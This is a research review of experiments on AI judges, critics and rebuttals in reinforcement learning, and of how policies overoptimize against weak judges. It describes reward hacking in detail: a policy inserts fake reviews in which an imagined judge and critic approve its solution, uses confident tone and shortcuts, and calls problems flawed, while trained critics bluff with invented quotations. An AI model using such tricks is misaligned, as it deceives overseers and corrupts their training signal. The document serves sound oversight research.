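Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised policy accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the same selection raised the judge's approval but lowered policy accuracy, even though best-of-20 is a KL distance of only about 2 nats. Adding a critic prevented this decline, and a reply from the policy raised accuracy further. The critic also helped on the proofs, but the reply hurt. Giving the policy more room to think instead of adding a critic improved its solutions but did not prevent the decline on programming.

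This is direct evidence that assistance can change how policy accuracy responds to optimization, at least with an AI judge. It is less clear whether the critic delays the peak or removes it. Arcadia Alignment notes that in some cases policy accuracy was starting to bend downward even with a critic, which would fit a delay. The main results come from only 28 problems, chosen because the model usually failed them, though the pattern was similar on another 30 chosen at random.

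Optimizing the critic as well made almost no difference on average. It helped on some programming problems, where the better critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed. One program, for example, used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried a few small cases and found that they all matched, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The judge's estimate fell to zero after a stronger critique, in which the critic said that with two arms of length one the answer is 4, while the formula gives 6.

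The program was wrong, but so was the critique. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a false calculation that was stated confidently. Selecting a critic only for its effect on the judge does not penalize such errors, and similar ones could lead the judge to reject a correct program.

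Best-of-n also chooses a solution separately for each problem, so it cannot train a policy to use a trick that fools the judge on every problem. Reinforcement learning can, and Kenton and colleagues used it to train both debaters in their 2026 study.

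## What happens to the peak and the decline when a policy is trained against an assisted judge?

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a policy against an AI judge, with and without an AI critic. Without the critic, the policy's accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked later and slightly higher, and then stayed near its peak.

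This is the most direct evidence so far on how assistance changes the curve, though no human rater took part. It is stronger evidence for a flatter decline than for a later peak, because the policy with a critic also trained more slowly, which could by itself delay the peak.

### How the experiment worked

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team left unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team trained the policy on half of them and measured its accuracy on the other half. The team had answers to all the problems but, except in one comparison run, used the answers only to measure accuracy.

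The team meant the judge to be less capable than the policy, as a person might be when supervising an advanced AI system. When the judge solved the held-out problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that and passed the judge after a little training.

The team compared four ways of rewarding the policy:

- No critic: the policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
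- Critic: a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides.
- Critic and rebuttal: the policy also replies to the critique before the judge decides.
- Answer key: a program compares the final answer with the correct one. This run shows roughly how much the policy could learn from a perfect judge.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The policy's reward was r, the share of verdicts that were approvals, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six verdicts were approvals, the policy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it deserved rejection.

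The policy and the critic were the same model with different instructions. Each could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text. Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary that they would keep only the policy's first solution after training. The critic and the rebuttal are there to make the training reward more accurate, so the team is willing to let the critic argue even for a bad case, as a defence lawyer would.

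### Reward, accuracy and the judge's verdicts

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That share is imprecise because the peak with the answer key comes from a single run. If that peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, about 75.9%, the 2.1 points would be roughly two thirds of the gap.

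The other two figures combine three runs without a critic and four with one. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with the critic, but says this is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, although solutions to a hard problem tend to all fail.

The way the team chose the peaks may also bias the comparison. For each run, it picked the best stretch of the curve and reported the accuracy of that same stretch, so lucky fluctuations inflate the measured peak. A curve that stays level for a long time has more chances of a lucky stretch than one that soon declines. The difference in peak height is therefore less certain than the difference in what happened after the peak.

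That later difference matters more in practice. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. Training for too long does less harm if the policy's accuracy stays near its peak.

To find out what was happening to the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Let TP be the number of right answers approved, FN the number of right answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers approved and TN the number of wrong answers rejected. Then

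MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The numerator is the number of right answers, times the number of wrong answers, times the judge's approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. If the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, the MCC is zero. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1.

A judge's performance can deteriorate in a way that shows more clearly in its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) than in its accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 68 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 83% of the time, and its MCC is about 0.53. After the policy is trained further, the judge approves 72 of the 75 right solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy has fallen only to 77%, but its MCC has halved to about 0.26.

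Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge approved. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and reward rose less.

### What the policy learned without a critic

Some crude tricks fooled the unassisted judge. The policy learned to write comments approving its own work, posing as the judge or as a critic that was not there. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

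In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed the eighth. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The policy assumed that letter 9 would always be the first typed after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The policy's solution included an imaginary review in which the critic "can't find flaws" and the judge finds the logic clean. The real judge then repeated the policy's reasoning and approved the answer.

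A human rater would probably be suspicious of a solution that included a favourable review of itself. The size of the decline without a critic may therefore be better evidence about AI judges than about people. The shortcuts and the confident tone are closer to what misled the human raters in the study by Wen and colleagues.

With a critic, the late solutions did not show the same tricks, although the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one case, the policy was asked for the minimum of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic pointed out that no suitable numbers give this value, because an equation that should have three positive solutions has only one real solution at that value. The judge worked through the argument and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge checking only the answer's rough size would have had no reason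 to object.

Tricks of this kind also carry over easily from one problem to another. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the training problems. The policy rewarded by the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones. For the policy rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward between familiar and new problems widened much less. The team suggests that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills apply only to some. If so, a policy that learns to fool the judge on a few problems could give worse answers to many others.

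### How much of the delay is real?

The number of training steps before the peak can't be compared fairly with and without the critic, because the team also changed the training when it added the critic. It cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a quarter to keep the training of the two players stable. It also used only about half of each batch to train the policy to solve problems, and the rest to train the critic.

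A difference in learning rate could move the peak a long way. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If d also grows in proportion to the learning rate, a policy trained at a quarter of the rate needs four times as many steps to move the same distance. A peak at 10% of training would then shift to 40%, even if the critic had no effect, and 40% is about where accuracy levelled off with a critic.

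The same reasoning casts some doubt on the flatter decline. On these assumptions, a run with a critic gets about as far from its starting point by the end as a run of equal length without one gets in a quarter of its steps. The decline might have needed more time to appear. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison has no unassisted run at the lower rate.

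Two findings suggest that the critic did more than slow the policy down. First, the peak was higher, and moving more slowly along the same curve would not raise its highest point. This is not conclusive, because a lower learning rate can sometimes improve a model by itself. Second, when the team matched policies against critics from slightly different stages of training, later policies did better than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of training, then stopped improving consistently. Later critics stopped improving at around 25%. A policy that was only moving slowly toward better tricks should have kept gaining against a fixed critic.

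Plotting accuracy against KL distance instead of steps would remove the direct effect of the learning rate. The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. In one stage of Wang's experiments with unassisted judges, the effect of policy size on onset depended on whether the comparison used steps or KL distance.

But KL distance could also overstate how strongly the policy was optimized for approval. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to its reward, which increases the KL distance without affecting approval or quality. In the DeepMind experiment, the same model wrote the solutions and learned to write critiques, so some of the distance its solutions moved could be a side effect of training the critic.

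Approval is a third possible scale, since training directly increases it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against approval than against KL distance. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment plotted policy accuracy against approval in its best-of-n experiments, and it expects the slope of that curve to carry over to reinforcement learning better than its height. However, the same level of approval means different things with and without a critic. An 80% approval rate is more impressive when the judge has read the best case against each solution than when the judge has heard no objections.

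A critic may also protect accuracy by limiting how much approval the policy gains. Without a critic, approval kept rising after accuracy had peaked. Approval rose less with a critic, so the policy may have had fewer chances to move into the region where accuracy falls. The critic would then work partly by slowing optimization, as a KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Slowing optimization could keep accuracy near 72.6%, but it would not by itself raise accuracy to 74.7%.

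Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning can be used to estimate roughly how much delay the higher peak implies. Suppose the policy started at 66% accuracy, so that the critic raised its largest gain from 6.6 points to 8.7. If the critic changed only α, the peak would lie about a third further out in d, or about 1.7 times as far in KL distance, which is a modest delay. Accuracy would still fall after the peak, and just as steeply at any given multiple of the peak distance. This is only an illustration, because the formula describes reward-model scores rather than percentages of correct answers.

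A simple control would help more than any choice of scale. The team could train the policy without a critic at the lower learning rate, for at least four times as many steps, and log the KL distance of the solutions in both cases.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team also made the judge much less able to solve the problems itself by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. The judge's MCC was more stable with a critic and most stable with both a critic and a rebuttal, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order.

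With the rebuttal, the policy trained against the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, probably because that judge's verdicts were already reliable. Rebuttals also neither helped nor harmed the verdicts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but that test involved no training, so it would miss a benefit that appears only as the players learn.

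The most informative comparison is between the weakened judge with a rebuttal and the ordinary judge with only a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, and the two policies ended up almost equally accurate. Kenton and colleagues tentatively conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is initially. A low MCC did slow the policy's learning.

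This fits the distinction between α and β. Mistakes that behave like noise only slow the policy's gains. A falling MCC means the policy is moving toward solutions the judge gets wrong, and this movement eventually reverses the gains.

A developer choosing between two kinds of assistance would therefore have to train a policy with each one, at least briefly, to see how quickly the judge's verdicts deteriorate.

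Slower training may again explain part of the pattern. At each step, the training program chose one turn of the exchange at random, sampled several versions of it and trained on those. On average, it chose the original solution half the time with a critic and a third of the time when there was also a rebuttal. Verdicts would therefore deteriorate somewhat more slowly with a rebuttal even if its content were useless. Slower training would not easily explain why the policy also became more accurate.

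### Remedies that did without a critic

The critic would deserve less credit if just any extra structure helped the judge. But the DeepMind team tried two other changes, and both worked worse than giving the judge a single ordinary solution.

In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it thought was better. The policy exploited the judge faster in this setup, because the judge often chose between the solutions based on something other than correctness. The team had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to believe an incorrect one.

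This seems to conflict with the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, in which hearing a case for each of two answers brought most of the benefit of debate. But the two sides in that experiment always defended opposite answers, so one of them had to be right. In the DeepMind experiment, both solutions came from the same policy, so they could share a mistake or use the same trick, and choosing the better of two wrong solutions still rewards a wrong one. Comparing solutions helps training satisfy the judge's preferences more efficiently, which is harmful if those preferences are flawed.

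In the second, the policy had to divide its solution into short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. The team suspects that following the format used up some of the model's capacity for mathematics. Nobody examined these solutions closely, so it is unclear how they fooled the judge.

In preliminary runs, having a critic gave results similar to or worse than having none when the judge could declare a draw or the critic did not learn. The benefit seems to depend on the details of the contest between policy and critic, including a strict limit on critique length.

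### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result at about the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, as both policy and critic, using the harder questions in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. As in the DeepMind study, they compared policies trained with and without a critic to one rewarded by the answer key. In one setup with a critic, the critic objected, the policy replied, and the critic responded last.

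The policy's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training in every version. With the small judge, policies trained with a critic did better than the one trained without a critic but worse than the one trained with the answer key. With a stronger judge, all versions did about equally well, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

In the version where the critic spoke last, however, the small judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, although the policy's accuracy kept rising. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

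Both can happen because training compares solutions with one another. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the critic lowers the approval of all solutions by the same amount, the average falls too, and the ranking of the solutions does not change.

Suppose 80% of the policy's solutions are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 80% of the time. Later, a more aggressive critic reduces both approval rates by 50 percentage points, to 40% and 10%. The verdicts are now correct only half the time, but the policy has the same incentive to be right, because a right solution is still 30 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one.

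How much the judge's errors harm the policy depends on their direction. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, the judge approved more and more wrong solutions, and the policy learned to write them. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, which did the policy little harm. DeepMind saw something similar when it told both the policy and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The policy soon stopped following the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts less accurate, but the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

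If the critic wins every time, the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, so the reward no longer depends on whether a solution is right. That may be part of why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's early runs, which put no limit on the length of critiques.

The experiment by Wells and colleagues doesn't show whether a critic delays or flattens overoptimization, because accuracy never declined even without one. It used a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the instructions for the versions with a critic than for the version without. It does provide some evidence that a critic can help a policy learn from a weak judge, and a warning that a judge can deteriorate badly during such training.

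The two teams disagree about why their judges fared differently. Kenton and colleagues attribute it to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems artificially harder. DeepMind's policy still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticize solutions. This difference could matter because a critic that must always object has few real errors to report when most solutions are right.

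Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. Their critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, had no incentive to be honest and always spoke last. They expect the same behaviour with other models and problems.

Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because they also applied to DeepMind's critic when there was no rebuttal, and the judge's MCC held up. Critique length is a likelier cause than either team suggests. DeepMind limited its critic to between 50 and 150 words, while the critic in the other experiment could write several hundred. In DeepMind's early runs, before it introduced the limit, its critic also came to win almost every time, even though the problems were hard and the policy had plenty left to learn. Neither team has varied problem difficulty and critique length separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

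## How strong must the judge and the assistant be, compared with the policy?

The DeepMind experiment tested one policy with one main judge and a critic that was a copy of the policy. Developers will train stronger policies, so a later peak or a flatter decline is much less useful if it disappears with the next model. The evidence so far tentatively suggests that a judge's own quality matters more than how much stronger or weaker it is than the policy. But this evidence comes from AI judges, and few experiments used a judge clearly weaker than the policy.

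### Two accounts of the pace

Wang distinguishes two explanations of how quickly a policy learns to exploit its judge. On the *gap account*, the pace depends on the difference in capability between judge and policy. On the *judge account*, it depends on the judge alone.

Suppose a developer keeps the same judge and assistant for three generations of policies. If the gap account is right, each generation exploits them after less optimization than the last, so the assistant has to improve as fast as the policy. If the judge account is right, exploitation begins after about the same amount of optimization each time, so the developer only has to make the assisted judge good enough once.

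Kenton and colleagues lean toward the gap account, writing that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Weakening their judge did speed up exploitation, but it both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between it and the policy, so both accounts predict this result. Telling them apart requires an experiment that varies the policy and the judge separately.

### Small policies against eight judges

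Wang did this with two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems. Wang trained them against eight frozen AI judges, in twelve combinations of policy and judge. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the answer key, and was asked if the final answer was correct. The reward reflected how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

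For each combination, Wang set a pass mark that 80% of right answers reached before training. Some wrong answers reached it too. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed at the start and FPR is the share that pass now, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

If 20% of wrong answers passed at first and 60% pass later, h is 0.4/0.8, or one half. Onset is the first training step at which h reaches a set level and stays there for two measurements in a row. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau. The table shows the four judges used with both policies, with the level for onset set at h = 30%.

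| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | step 14 | step 17 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | step 17 | step 23 | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | step 19 | step 34 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | step 49 | step 45 | 37% | 41% |

Changing the judge affects depth much more than changing the policy does. Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Over the twelve combinations, the rank correlation between quality and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool better judges less deeply. A judge's size was a poor substitute for its quality, since three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different model families ended at depths of 37%, 67% and 85% against the same policy.

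Wang planned two comparisons of onset in advance. In the first, the smaller policy faced the 3B Qwen judge and the larger policy the 7B one. The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy, so the gap account predicts that it would resist for at least as long. But the smaller policy overcame half of its judge's remaining resistance by about step 26, while the larger one needed about 90 steps against the 7B judge. The second comparison had the same result, with 19 steps against 37.

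These results are evidence against a pure gap account, but they do not establish the judge account, because each comparison changed the policy as well as the judge. With only two policies, judge quality and the judge's lead over the policy rise and fall together across most of the twelve combinations. Onset correlated at 0.51 with judge quality and 0.15 with the lead, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

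A simpler check is to compare the two policies against the same judge, along each row of the table. If the gap account is right, the stronger policy should break through sooner. At the 30% level, it took longer against three of the four judges. At the 50% level, it was about twice as fast against the 7B judge, but both policies' average depth against that judge was below 50%, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never reached that level.

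The more serious limitation is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6B judge for the 1.5B policy. The policy fooled it no sooner than it fooled a judge of its own size, but the small judge came from a newer model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). This comparison therefore doesn't test the case of a person supervising a system far more capable than she is.

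The curve also lacked the usual rise. Accuracy on new problems gained no more than four percentage points, on average across runs, before it levelled off or fell in any combination of judge and policy. The larger policy gained 5.4 points with the answer key as the reward, so it could improve more than it did with the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key. Wang's onset therefore marks when the judge starts to fail, which may not be when true quality peaks. The size of the fall bears more directly on the question of slope. Accuracy held steady against the 7B judge but fell from 33% to 9% when the smaller policy trained against the weakest Qwen judge.

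The wrong answers that the 7B judge accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes in confident prose. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. An assistant no more capable than the policy could catch that error by redoing the sum.

### Larger policies under the same reward model

Gao and colleagues had similarly found that overoptimization depended little on policy size. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, although the researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner, and the reward model overestimated both by almost the same amount. One reward model had only 12 million parameters, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size. This covers the case missing from Wang's experiment, at least for reward models.

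Their tentative explanation is that training on feedback mostly reweights what the starting policy would already write, and that a larger policy just starts with a better model of human writing. They also warn that two sizes are too few to show a trend.

Other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, and another in which a 6.9B model overoptimized less than a 1B model. The second result is hard to interpret because it came from methods in which the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

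*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the size of both the judge and the policy. Policies were trained to write stories against AI judges, and a 32B-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes measured the quality. When judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, increasing their size kept improving a 4B policy even once the judge was larger than the policy. This fits the judge account, but the judge's growing lead over the policy would have the same effect.

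Raychev and colleagues also found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the policies trained against them reached a lower peak. This complicates the judge account, although the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed set may not protect a judge during training.

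### Oversight as a function of the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the capability gap without any training. They had AI models of varying capability play games, including a debate before a judge, in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They measured general capability by each model's Chatbot Arena rating and fitted a curve relating this rating to skill in each role.

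With a gap of 400 rating points, debate leads to the right verdict an estimated 51.7% of the time, based on the fits. At that gap, users would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. Flipping a coin would give the right verdict half the time, so debate adds almost nothing there.

The fitted curves for debate support the gap account less strongly than this suggests. On three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. If debaters' skill at this really doesn't increase with their capability, the judge's success depends on the judge's own level, and the gap matters only because a larger gap can mean a weaker judge.

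Results were less favourable when one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another inspected the code. The attackers' skill rose faster with general capability than the inspectors' did. Stronger attackers succeeded more often mainly because their flaws more often worked as intended, and their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. All of these models were following instructions to deceive, and none had been optimized against the judge, so the results show the effect of capability but not of optimization.

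### How good is good enough?

If the judge account is right, some level of judge quality should be enough. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives such a threshold from a simple model of reinforcement learning in which answers are either right or wrong. The threshold is based on J, the judge's approval rate for right answers minus its approval rate for wrong ones. Wrong answers gradually disappear if J is positive, and right answers do if it is negative. A judge who approves 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is therefore good enough, although learning will be slow. The threshold does not depend on the policy's capability.

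Real test suites for programs seem to meet this standard easily. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families against test suites that let some wrong programs through, and the share of such programs did not grow in any family. But close to half of the reward that leaked past the tests went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that the study could identify beforehand.

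That concentration makes the threshold less reliable, because the model uses one approval rate for all wrong answers and keeps the judge's rates fixed. The assisted rater in the earlier example approves 85% of correct programs and about 9% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.76. But she approves 90% of programs with the time-zone fault, and for those J is −0.05. J would have to exceed the threshold for every kind of wrong answer that the policy can produce. A stronger policy may produce new kinds, in which case the gap would matter after all.

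### When a critic is strong enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker judge on contest programming problems and grid puzzles. The stronger model wrote an answer, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the model argued for its own answer with no critic.

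The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, and how often the judge checked claims for itself when it reached a correct verdict. The improvement is in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

| Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Gain from critic | Judge checks claims, without → with critic |
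|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (programs) | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (programs) | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

(The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The last two are indistinguishable from zero.)

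In the three pairings where the judge improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge also checked claims less often once it had a critic, tending to summarize the critic's objection as if it were testimony. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the difference, because the larger Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B were each about nine points better than their judges at solving problems, but only the Qwen judge improved. Checking was easier than solving for every model, so that was not enough either.

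The paper concludes that both conditions are necessary, but they failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show what happens when only one fails. The critic and judge also came from the same developer each time, so they could miss the same mistakes.

Where the critic helped, the judge's false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. The judge's score came within three points of the critic's. Adding a good critic was therefore much like replacing the judge with a better one, which on the judge account should make exploitation shallower. For that to last, the critic would have to stay better than the judge at classifying each new policy's answers. A human rater would also have to keep checking, but in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people who saw an AI's verdict tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

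### Why a rebuttal helped only under training

A single critique produced nearly all the benefit in these tests. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases when the two sides replied to each other after that. But in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal made a weakened judge clearly more reliable.

The critics made different kinds of mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic had not been trained to win, and most of its errors were failures to object to a wrong answer. A reply from the policy cannot supply the missing objection. By contrast, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against the weakened judge learned to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. The policy can point out in a reply that a quotation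 is invented. The standard judge, which gained nothing from a rebuttal, could work through the mathematics itself.

If this explanation is right, tests with untrained critics will underestimate the value of a rebuttal. Slower training of the policy, discussed earlier, could also account for part of the benefit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking critics from several stages of training and asking the same weak judge for verdicts with and without a rebuttal. If bluffing is the reason, the rebuttal should help more with critics from later stages.

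### Predicting exploitation before training

A developer with a new policy would like to know in advance whether the current judge and assistant are still good enough. Wang tried eight measurements that a developer can take before training. The most promising one, chosen on the first eight combinations, did no better than judge quality on three new judges. Judge quality ranked the three correctly, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

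Lyu and colleagues had more success by measuring the policy and the judge together. They counted the rewards that a known loophole would earn per training step. With 256 answers per step, a loophole that appears in 2% of them and succeeds 60% of the time earns about three rewards.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the loophole that scored highest on this measure. It first exploited the loophole the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the loophole it used most often in only two. In six further runs, the team recorded predictions before training and correctly named both the loophole and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

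On this evidence, neither account is complete, because the risk depends on how the judge's weaknesses match the policy's habits. A stronger policy might use crude loopholes less often but make persuasive errors more often. Task difficulty also matters. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on those it solved five to seven times. When right answers are rare, an accepted loophole stands out more from the other attempts, so training reinforces it more strongly. A better policy would solve the same problems more often, but developers tend to move on to harder ones.

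The same method could be applied to an assisted judge, by measuring which of the policy's errors still win approval after the judge has seen the critic's feedback. Nobody appears to have tried this. The runs suggest that an assistant gains little by catching only one flaw. When the team blocked the first loophole a policy had exploited, the policy began exploiting another just 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

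The predictions also covered only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a loophole that the judge accepted even more often. The method needs a list of known loopholes. A fluent solution with a wrong sum, like the 31 pictures, would not be on that list, so a developer would first have to find out which errors of that kind the policy makes.

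## Does exploitation move to the assistant?

In several experiments, exploitation did move to the assistant, although the policy sometimes improved anyway. This can happen in four ways. The policy may learn to make errors that the assistant misses. An assistant that is also being trained may learn to fool the judge. The policy and assistant may share blind spots because they are copies of one model or learned from similar data. The policy may also support a wrong answer with an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw.

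Most of the evidence comes from AI judges. In training runs, critics have learned to fool these judges. Researchers have studied shared blind spots on fixed sets of questions, without optimizing anything. They have also seen tangled arguments in debates between people.

### Errors that a frozen assistant misses

If the assistant stays the same while the policy trains, training makes the errors the assistant misses more common, so a critic that at first exposes nine in ten of the policy's wrong answers may eventually expose only one in ten.

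Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and got results similar to or worse than those with no critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the policy. The policy may have learned to exploit the frozen critic, or the critic may never have helped. Even their trained critic often conceded early in training, and a critic that concedes too readily adds its endorsement to wrong solutions. Evidence that exploitation moved to the critic would require showing that a frozen critic helped at first and then stopped helping, but the team reports only the overall outcome.

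In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiment, critics that nobody had optimized provided nearly all the benefit, which suggests that frozen critics can work. Both results could hold if a frozen critic withstands light but not heavy optimization. The models, judges and tasks differed too much to plot the two experiments on one curve.

A policy takes much longer to find some gaps than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers added a bonus to an AI judge's score for answers with a chosen feature. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit a bonus for particular words around step 116, one for a set layout around step 301, and one for self-praise around step 478. It exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with good answers early in training. The odds of finding the favoured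 words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, compared with 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. As good answers become more common in training, so do the features that accompany them. If an assistant's gaps behave the same way, the policy will first find flaws typical of otherwise good answers, such as one wrong figure in a thorough explanation.

### Critics that fool the judge

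Training the critic can close such gaps. But the critic's reward then depends on the judge rejecting answers, and the critic can get the judge to reject an answer even when it has no real flaw.

With limits of 50 to 150 words, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues no longer won almost every time. But during training it still came to concede only rarely, even when told to confirm correct solutions. Critics given that instruction ended up acting just like critics told to make the strongest case against every solution. Some of their objections were fair, such as pointing out a skipped step. Others were disputes over the wording of the problem, which won some of the judge's eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

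When limited to 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the contest, though the policy's accuracy stayed stable. The limit therefore stops the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length, but not its other biases. It also restricts an honest critic, which can report a leap-year bug in a sentence but may need a page to explain a fault that arises from how six functions interact. The team expects critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

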